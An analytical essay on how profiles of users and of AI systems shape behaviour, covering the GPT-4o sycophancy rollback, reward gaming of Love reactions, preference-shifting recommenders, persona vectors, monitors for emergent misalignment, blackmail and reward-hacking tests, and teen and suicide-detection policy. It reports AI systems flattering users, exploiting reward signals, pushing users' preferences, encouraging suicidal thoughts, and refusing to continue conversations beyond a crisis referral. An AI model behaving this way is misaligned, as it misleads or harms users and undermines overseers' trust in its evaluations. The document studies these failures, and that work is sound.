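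People leave a Love reaction on only about one answer in a thousand, so even a 28% increase would mean roughly three more reactions per 10,000 answers. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because new users who left more Love reactions were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. That correlation may only mean that people who already like the chatbot leave more of these reactions. Users often leave them to end a conversation warmly, and one version of the model learned to exploit this by repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

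In the paper's results, the helpfulness score fell further as the weight on Love reactions increased, and the safety score fell in both versions. These results are less favourable than the paper's introduction, which describes the 28% increase as achieved while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The Love reward model also penalised some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react with Love to a refusal. In manual checks, the most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone.

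*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on the same idea but, instead of one reaction, predicts several user behaviours over different periods. Developers can then see which behaviour the model is exploiting and penalise it. This should make tricks like the repeated goodbyes easier to find if one of the chosen behaviours reveals the harm.

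In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found evidence that real users sometimes reward harmful answers. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. For example, some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

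In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would reward some of the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues worried about. Users who send feedback may differ from those who don't, and the result doesn't show that Claude had learned to single out susceptible people. Some people sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given at the time could not have recorded that regret.

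### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

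The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

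OpenAI was more cautious about memory. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but wrote that "we don’t have evidence that it broadly increases it". PRISK, the later evaluation by Wang and colleagues, found more sycophancy when models received profiles, but it used other models and gave them far more explicit preferences. Neither source shows how much memory contributed to the April update's sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not publish results for versions with individual changes removed.

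User approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The people who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with their reactions. The ratings had helped to train the model, and similar signals then helped to approve it. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the live test too. Han and colleagues propose using their predicted Love score to block releases that would reduce positive reactions, but they warn against using it without separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

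In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it also committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the live test looked good. Removing every agreeable habit would displease some users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions it studied, including a mental health professional's defence of ChatGPT's affirming style.

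### When the user changes too

In the worked example, the user's true interest in reassurance stayed at 0.2 while the profile drifted away from it. But a person who gets a reassuring answer to every money question for a year may start to want reassurance. If their true interest rose to 0.5, a profile of 0.5 would become accurate because the assistant had acted on the profile.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies this possibility for systems that recommend things like videos or products. One of its models has the same form as the worked example, but describes the user's actual interest instead of the system's estimate. Each new value is the old one times a multiplier, plus a constant. When the multiplier is greater than 1, the interest grows without limit.

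The researchers also simulated a user whose interests shifted slightly with every click or missed click. Four of the five recommendation methods quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. Recommending items at random slowed the drift but didn't stop it. In practice, a little random exploration could speed it up by helping the system find the items users become attached to fastest. Better predictions didn't prevent the drift either, because a system that knew the user's interests exactly would keep offering the items they already liked most. A steadily growing supply of new items could prevent it by letting the system limit how often it showed each one. These results depend on the assumed behaviour of the simulated user, and the studies of real platforms that the paper reviews have conflicting findings on whether people's interests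 narrow.

A system may also gain from changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends this. If people who like one kind of video click more, the system can increase its clicks by getting more people to like that kind. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained this way pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next click did so too, though less strongly.

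One proposal is to estimate how people's preferences would have changed with random recommendations, then penalise a recommender for choices that would not have appealed to people with those preferences. In a simulation, this reduced unwanted shifts in preferences while keeping users engaged. The method errs on the side of caution, because it also penalises a recommender for introducing somebody to music they are glad to have discovered.

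If a system can change what people want, somebody has to decide which of their preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob. At first, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores seeing one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores each new one at +100. After three conspiracy theories, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

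The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them. A system that counts only Bob's final opinion has an even stronger incentive to convert him, because his original objection no longer matters. One that always follows the user's original preferences avoids this but can prevent the user from changing. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the start might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since clickbait works in a single step.

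### Doesn't all advice change what people want?

One objection to this theory is that it makes ordinary help look suspicious. A good teacher can get a pupil to enjoy poetry, and people often go to a therapist because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues accept this in the 2024 paper and note that influence may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Their reply is to allow influence that every version of the person would welcome. The outcome must be at least as good as if the system had done nothing, judged by each set of preferences the system could bring about. Teaching somebody to budget might pass if they would be glad of it both before and after. Converting Bob fails because his original self objects. But people's earlier and later selves often disagree, and sometimes the only option that passes is to do nothing.

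Another reply concerns how the change happens. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece by academics, distinguishes between giving people information that helps them decide, briefly changing their emotional state, and changing their preferences for the system's own ends. An assistant that explains the extra £600 or so in interest might change which loan somebody wants, and few people would call that manipulation. But the academics admit that these cases are hard to tell apart using behavioural data, which record only that the system acted and the person then did something.

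Sharma and colleagues instead ask whether people end up with accurate beliefs, and whether their judgements and actions reflect their own values. Somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has changed their behaviour and lost a skill, but is not worse off in this sense. The distinction is sensible, but it is harder to apply when the system has changed the values themselves.

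It may be easier for developers to check what the system gains from a change in the user, since they can do this without deciding which of the user's preferences are authentic. A chatbot trained on ratings gets a higher reward when users become easier to please, whereas a teacher can influence a pupil without earning more for a similar change. But this incentive is only part of the problem, because Jiang and colleagues' simulation produced large changes even with methods that did not plan to change anyone.

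People can also tell an assistant how they want to change. A user might ask it to help them become calmer about money, but also to keep showing them the total interest even if they later say they would rather not see it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which a woman called Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. They don't think there is a formula for deciding which request the assistant should follow.

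## What if the profile describes the AI system itself?

Developers also keep profiles of their AI systems. Besides test results, these might contain scores for traits such as flattery, a log of incidents, and an agent's notes about itself. A developer can limit its use of a profile to deciding whether a model is ready for release, but the profile can also change the system it describes. An agent may read it at the start of a session, developers may use it to adjust the model's internal activity, and later models may train on text that contains it.

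Giving the system a description of itself can also make that description true. "You are blunt", placed at the top of a model's context, works as an instruction even if the model was not blunt before.

### Files that an agent reads about itself

OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, loads a folder of text files when an agent starts a session. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and another, AGENTS.md, contains its working rules. Nous Research makes a similar agent called Hermes, which puts SOUL.md first in the system prompt. It advises users to put instructions about tone and directness in that file and to keep project instructions in AGENTS.md.

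Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested how much these files matter. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where AI agents post and comment. A timer started a session about every 20 minutes, giving roughly 400 sessions per agent. The control agent had OpenClaw's default personality file. Four others used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed from the control only in SOUL.md:

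| Agent | Average words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Mirror | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Control | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 |
| Explainer | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 |

The longest average was 28 times the shortest. In the other two experiments, agents with different models averaged between 96 and 216 words, and agents with different working rules averaged between 66 and 93.

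These are large differences, but each condition had only one agent, and that agent's sessions weren't independent because it kept a running history. The prompt that started each session told the personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents with different models didn't get this reminder. Oracle was told to speak rarely, so its short posts mainly show that the model followed instructions. The disagreement count included words as mild as "but" and "however".

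An agent can also write its own profile. In its default SOUL.md, OpenClaw encourages the agent to update its files and asks it to tell the user if it changes SOUL.md itself. Wilson and colleagues blocked changes to SOUL.md, citing an earlier case in which an agent's personality drifted and it became hostile. An agent that could edit the file could create a feedback loop like the one in user profiles. It might have a few arguments, write "I'm the one who challenges people", and argue more after reading this in the next session.

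The study provides little evidence about the effect of ordinary memory. Of the two agents with cautious working rules, the one that kept its memory posted in 4 communities, and the one whose memory the researchers wiped before each session posted in 11. The researchers suggest that memory leads to habits. But of the two agents with more freedom, the one with memory visited 8 communities and the one without visited 5.

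### Measuring a trait inside a model

Researchers can look for a trait such as sycophancy by grading a model's answers or by examining its activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced persona vectors for the second approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The researcher collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

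Suppose the activations contained only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for plain ones. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling it to length 1. This is the persona vector v. If a new answer has activations h = (2.5, 4), its score is:

h · v = 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5

Real models have thousands of these numbers, but the calculation is the same. A developer can monitor the score, or steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it generates an answer. A negative multiple should make the answer less flattering.

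The same vector can help screen training data. The developer runs a proposed training answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt through the model, then compares their scores on the vector. If the proposed answer scores much higher for sycophancy, training on it may make the model more sycophantic, so the developer can remove it or check it by hand.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study models after training, and shows why the trait names need careful interpretation. A model fine-tuned on human answers scored 2.4 standard deviations higher than the original for "impolite" and 1.5 higher for "evil". A blunter tone could raise both scores, so the human answers were not necessarily evil. The paper describes such scores as "operational readouts", not independent psychological assessments.

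Several trait scores together can work better than one. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) had linked this problem to an internal feature that resembles a "misaligned persona". Nghiem and colleagues measured seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, in copies of four open models saved during training. They trained a program to predict from these scores how often each copy would give misaligned answers.

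The seven-trait monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous copies and falsely flagged 5 of 251 safe ones on training datasets it had not seen. A single "evil" persona vector missed 8 dangerous copies and falsely flagged 64 safe ones. The monitor takes much less work than testing the behaviour of every copy, but it rarely gave early warning. Of 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold, 16 at the same point, and four later. It also transferred poorly to some models. On a larger Qwen model, the main version missed every dangerous copy until the researchers recalibrated it, and it still missed 16.4% afterwards.

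A model's persona can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with Anthropic co-authors, examined three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. It found a direction in the models' activations that roughly measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to this persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to move them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

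Lu and colleagues reduced such responses with activation capping, which adjusts the activations only when they leave a normal range along this direction. They report that this did not make the models less capable.

The effects of steering also need testing, because they vary by trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding a vector for carelessness raised a model's score by 81 points on a 100-point scale, while adding a vector for an antisocial trait raised it by only 4.9 points, from 7.7 to 12.6. The paper attributes this resistance to safety training, but reports that some risky personality settings could still weaken a model's safety.

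### Do descriptions of bad AI make AI worse?

A published profile of one model can become training data for another. If developers and journalists keep writing that AI systems deceive people, a future model might learn that this is how AI systems behave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this possibility and suggests filtering such text out of the training data. It also warns that filtering could make models worse at helping with safety research.

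In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, but contained no demonstrations of it. Depending on the documents, the models became more or less likely to exploit such flaws. The researchers presented the results as preliminary.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger test by training four small models from scratch. One saw ordinary web text. Another saw the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. The models then answered questions that offered a choice between a good action and a bad one. The invented documents covered the situations in some of these questions, but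 not in a held-out set:

| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad AI raised the rate of bad choices by six points on the situations they described and had no effect on the others. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the 51% could also mean that this model had no preference. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but this also removed neutral and positive discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss of negative descriptions alone.

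All four models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The benefit of the documents about good AI mostly lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

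OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested these documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, and then trained it in reasoning. The expected differences appeared on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but were smaller. In more realistic chats, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than one trained on neither, and the three were about equal on tasks where they acted as agents. The model trained on documents about bad AI did best on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and notes that using more documents or training on them earlier might have had a larger effect.

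Anthropic got better results by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These documents described a general character and its values, whereas OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about particular choices, which may explain some of the difference in results.

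So favourable descriptions can improve behaviour, at least in some models, but there is little evidence that reports of bad behaviour make capable models worse. The risk of making models worse is therefore a weak reason for a company to keep its incident reports secret. A company that is worried about this can publish the reports and leave them out of its own training data.

### When a test becomes a training target

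Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on scenarios that closely resembled a test. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of test cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the answers reduced it to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

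A test covers only a small sample of situations, and its score is useful because the model will probably behave similarly in others. Training on the test makes the score a weaker guide to behaviour elsewhere, since the model can raise its score by learning what these particular cases have in common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

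For example, suppose an assistant sticks to a correct answer in 70% of cases when the user objects. The developer writes 2,000 test questions, uses a random half to correct the model, and holds back the rest:

| | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests used for correction | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| Held-out tests | 70% | 76% | 6 |

The second score, 76%, is the better estimate of how the assistant now behaves. About three-quarters of the apparent gain did not carry over to new questions. In 10,000 similar conversations, the developer would expect 500 failures based on the first score and 2,400 based on the second.

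The six-point gain is uncertain. With 1,000 held-out questions, its approximate 95% interval runs from 2 to 10 points. With 100, it would run from −6 to 18, so the developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped.

Held-out tests also lose value if the developer keeps using them to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions would all succeed 76% of the time in the long run, and the developer picks the one with the highest score on 100 held-out questions. If their errors were unrelated, the winner would score about 84% on average through luck alone. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because the versions would fail some of the same questions. But the developer would still need fresh questions to measure the winner's true success rate.

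A random split also puts the same kind of question in both halves, so the 76% may not apply to a long conversation in which the user objects five times. Anthropic found the problem with its training because its audits covered different situations.

### Correcting faults without losing the evidence

Developers need evidence of a fault to correct it. If they never trained on test results or incident reports, they would have to leave users with known faults. They can train on this evidence if they reserve other evidence to judge whether the correction worked. When they find a new fault in a held-out test, they can train on the cases that exposed it and write new test cases to replace them.

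In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with this kind of separation. AI agents developed methods for fixing ten alignment failures, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were meant to fix. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. The ten failures were already well understood, so they were easier to test for than faults nobody has noticed.

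Keeping training cases separate from test cases leaves less data for each, which is a serious problem for rare failures. A company with six reports of a dangerous response can't learn much by training on three and testing on the other three. It would have to write new cases, and these might miss whatever caused the original failures.

People should also approve changes before they take effect. OpenClaw's default file includes an instruction for the agent to tell the user when it edits its personality, but by then the edit has been made. The agent could instead propose the new wording and wait for approval. For a change to a model, the person approving it should see both the 76% and the 95% figures.

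### Choosing a personality to suit a user

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) notes that an AI system's personality can include a backstory. One of its examples is Monday, a custom version of ChatGPT that is moody with everybody, like somebody dreading the start of the week. Personalisation can instead change the content of an answer without changing the assistant's manner.

The two kinds of profile combine when a system uses a user's profile to choose its own personality. FPF expects this to become more common, and describes a companion app that could look at a new user's social media and create a companion with particular political leanings.

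Testing personalities and user profiles separately could miss problems that arise when the system uses the profile to select the personality. Suppose an assistant has a soothing personality and a blunt one, and the soothing one sometimes leaves out the total interest when it compares loans. Most users notice the omission and ask about it. If the system gives the soothing personality mainly to people it has labelled "anxious about money, easily reassured", the omission reaches those who may be least likely to ask. The soothing personality's average score could look acceptable, and a paired-profile test with the personality held fixed might find no difference. The test would have to let the system select a personality for each profile, as it does in the real product.

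A well-matched personality could also lead people to reveal more about themselves. FPF warns that users may disclose more to a companion that always seems accepting, or that expresses sadness when they haven't confided in it for a while. The company could then build a more detailed profile, and the companion could use it to seem even more understanding.

There is still little evidence that matching a chatbot's style to people's personalities works. Rahman and colleagues found no clear effect, but they tested only a single conversation about shares, whereas a companion app may have months of conversations about somebody's private life.

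Deleting a profile entry may not undo its effect on the assistant's personality. If the user removes "easily reassured" but the assistant keeps the soothing manner it adopted because of that entry, the entry still affects its answers. The system would have to choose the personality again without the entry, or let the user choose.

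## When should policy require a profile to change behaviour?

Sometimes a profile should change an answer whether or not the user wants it to. If a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT for a sexual roleplay, most people would want the response to depend on the user's age. A company could avoid needing an age profile by giving everyone the version meant for 14-year-olds, but adults would lose a lot.

Policy-required influence means that a profile may change behaviour only where a written policy names the trigger and the permitted effect. For example, a policy might be "if the system estimates that the user is under 18, it refuses sexual roleplay". The company then has to act on the estimate when the user asks for sexual roleplay, and may not use it for anything else, such as simplifying the user's loan advice.

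Restricting a profile in this way also makes it easier to test. When the line "anxious about money, easily reassured" sits in a model's context, it can affect any answer in any way. Under a written rule, separate software can compare the profile with the trigger and pass on only the result:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ), where sₜ = T(pₜ)

T is the trigger test and s is the setting it produces, such as "teen" or "adult". The model receives the setting but not the profile. With two settings, a tester can cover every effect the stored profile can have by running a paired-profile test on both, whereas free-text profiles would require testing an unlimited number of versions.

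However, nobody can list every useful effect in advance. If the rule applied to all profiles, ChatGPT could not have recommended a flash trigger to fit the user's camera housing unless somebody had written a policy about camera equipment. The rule makes more sense for profiles that could do serious harm if they are wrong or if the company misuses them. Even then, a written policy can be precise and still be bad, as with "Tell the parents whenever a teenager sounds sad", which names both a trigger and an effect.

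### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT's age prediction is close to this kind of rule. It uses signals such as hours of use to estimate whether a user is under 18, and the estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the more restricted version of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the reason: "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens".

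OpenAI has offered the restricted version as a separate product since 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically places users in it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Besides the limits on violent and sexual content, ChatGPT must not use romantic language with these users or imply that it has feelings. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, it can steer them to a mode that works through the problem in steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), teenagers also get more frequent break reminders and a warning before they upload private images. Parents who have linked accounts with their child can receive a notice in some high-risk situations, which now include some related to eating disorders. OpenAI shows no advertisements in teenagers' accounts.

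Most of these effects are specific enough to check. The homework feature is harder to check because it depends on guesses about both the user's age and their motives. Both guesses could be wrong for an adult taking an evening maths course.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on age information such as the date of birth, but not the ID itself. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. This is a better appeal than most profiles offer, because an ID establishes the user's age. But adults have to hand over more personal data to correct an unrequested guess, and verification is not available on every account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that paying adult subscribers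 were ending up in the teenage version, and quoted a Reddit user who wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies." Such complaints are evidence that the mistake happens, but we can't tell from them how often.

Appeals also correct only the error of giving an adult the teenage version, since a teenager given the adult version has good reason not to report the mistake.

OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rates. It has started to publish evaluations for under-18s, but these test how its models respond to teenagers, not whether the company can identify them. The only available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week. If that rate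 held for all of them, the system would have missed about 12 million. There is no comparable figure for adults misclassified as minors.

### How many of the flagged users are adults?

The missing figure matters more than the leaked one. Take a million accounts, and suppose that minors own 8% of them, or 80,000. A system that detects 90% of minors flags 72,000 and misses 8,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 920,000 adults, that adds 46,000 accounts:

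46,000 / (72,000 + 46,000) ≈ 0.39

The system classifies 95% of adults correctly, but adults still hold 39% of the flagged accounts because they far outnumber minors.

The 90% in this example is close to the 88% implied by the Wall Street Journal's figure, and using 88% would barely change the result. The 8% is less certain. A hundred million minors would be 8% of 1.25 billion weekly users, but 10% of a billion, which would lower the adult share of flagged accounts to a third. The rate of false alarms among adults makes a much bigger difference:

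| Adults wrongly flagged | Number per million accounts | Adult share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 11% |
| 5% | 46,000 | 39% |
| 10% | 92,000 | 56% |

Choosing the teenage version in doubtful cases moves the system down this table. If that raised detection from 90% to 95% and false alarms from 5% to 10%, the system would catch another 4,000 minors and restrict another 46,000 adults. Whether that is justified depends on what the restriction involves. An adult who loses violent roleplay and gets extra break reminders has not lost much, especially with a way to appeal. The same error rate would be very hard to defend if a flag locked the account.

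Appeals reduce the damage only if people use them. If a quarter of the 46,000 adults verified their age, 34,500 would remain in the teenage version, some because they had not noticed they were in it and others because they would not send a selfie.

### American laws on suicidal intent

Legislators have begun to require chatbots to respond to signs of suicide, whereas predicting ages was a company's choice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and most bots in video games.

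An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many referrals they made and which protocols they use, without any information that identifies users. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

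On a narrow reading, none of this needs a user profile. An operator could check each message, send the hotline number when something a user says triggers a referral, and keep a running total for the report, without storing anything about the person. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that in practice operators may analyse conversations and keep sensitive mental health data. The right to sue probably makes this more likely, since an operator might want records to prove that it sent a referral.

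SB 243 gives an operator a few extra duties toward users it "knows" to be minors, including reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. The bill doesn't specify whether an age estimate counts as knowledge. If it does, an operator that estimates ages takes on duties it might otherwise avoid.

The most disputed clause requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. Wrigley and Hanson count nearly a dozen states with laws on detecting suicidal expression, several with similar wording (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Future of Privacy Forum, July 2026). They know of no accurate and widely validated way to predict intent to self-harm at scale outside clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys through the day, but both methods depend on what people choose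 to report, and there is little agreement on which signals matter most.

Language models are fairly good at recognising suicide risk when someone states a plan. They are less reliable with passive thoughts of suicide, where a person thinks about death without intending to act. In one test that Wrigley and Hanson describe, a user wrote of wondering about death lately, but not about how or when. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information. Such misses would also make the annual reports misleading, because a low number of referrals could mean either that few users were at risk or that the system missed them.

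Wrigley and Hanson also see a conflict with privacy law. Laws in Washington and Connecticut can treat an inference about someone's mental state as health data and restrict its processing. Vermont would let people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data, so the data developers need to train detectors could end up missing the people most at risk. Removing identifying details from clinical records doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can also remove the context that a model has to learn from.

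The criticism about methods is strongest where a law requires prediction. Oregon's law covers self-harm "intent", which, as Wrigley and Hanson point out, an operator has to infer. California's basic duty begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and recognising an explicit statement is much easier than forecasting what somebody will do. The duty would be harder to meet if "suicidal ideation" turned out to include passive thoughts. The conflict with privacy law is plausible, but the article does not cite an operator that was unable to comply with both sets of rules. Checking messages without storing the result would reduce the conflict, though the check itself may still count as processing health data.

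Operators may also restrict more than the law requires. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that fear of liability has already led social media companies to restrict or ban discussion of suicide, which pushes people towards places with less oversight and support. A chatbot could satisfy a crisis protocol by giving a hotline number and then refusing to continue, even with a widow who wanted to talk about her husband's suicide. According to Wrigley and Hanson, none of the state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. A better rule would require the referral and forbid using it to replace the rest of the answer.

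### How often would a crisis flag be right?

Crises are much rarer than teenagers, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that 0.15% of a million accounts, or 1,500, belong to people in crisis in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 accounts, it adds 9,985 false alarms:

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12

Only about 12% of the flags are correct.

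The 0.15% matches a figure in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), but the two don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This estimate is based on what people typed, so it can miss people in crisis who type nothing explicit and include people who aren't in immediate danger. OpenAI also warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

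The other rates are invented, and a 1% false alarm rate is probably too high for explicit statements. OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at 0.15%, but if it counted the users its system flagged, the false alarm rate must have been below 1%, because a 1% rate would have wrongly flagged nearly 1% of users. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 57% of flags would be correct. Subtle signs are likely to produce more false alarms, and individual messages are harder still to flag correctly. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms, only about 4% of message flags would be correct.

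A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the action is mild. Showing a hotline number to 11,335 people to reach 1,350 seems reasonable. Another mild response is to switch models. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently. For a user flagged by mistake, the result is little worse than a slower answer.

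Sending someone to check on a user in person is different. Social networks were already trying to predict suicides when the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how often the resulting wellness checks ended in involuntary hospitalisation. At the invented rates, a policy of alerting a user's family or the police would produce nearly 10,000 false alerts a week per million accounts.

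### China's rules on emotional AI services

China requires providers to contact someone in certain cases. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has published a full translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, study tools and work assistants are covered only if they do this too.

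The measures tie what a provider notices to what it has to do:

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme mood swings | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life or health | Intervene, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| A major financial loss, under way or already suffered | The same |
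| A tendency towards excessive dependence or addiction | Show a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI |
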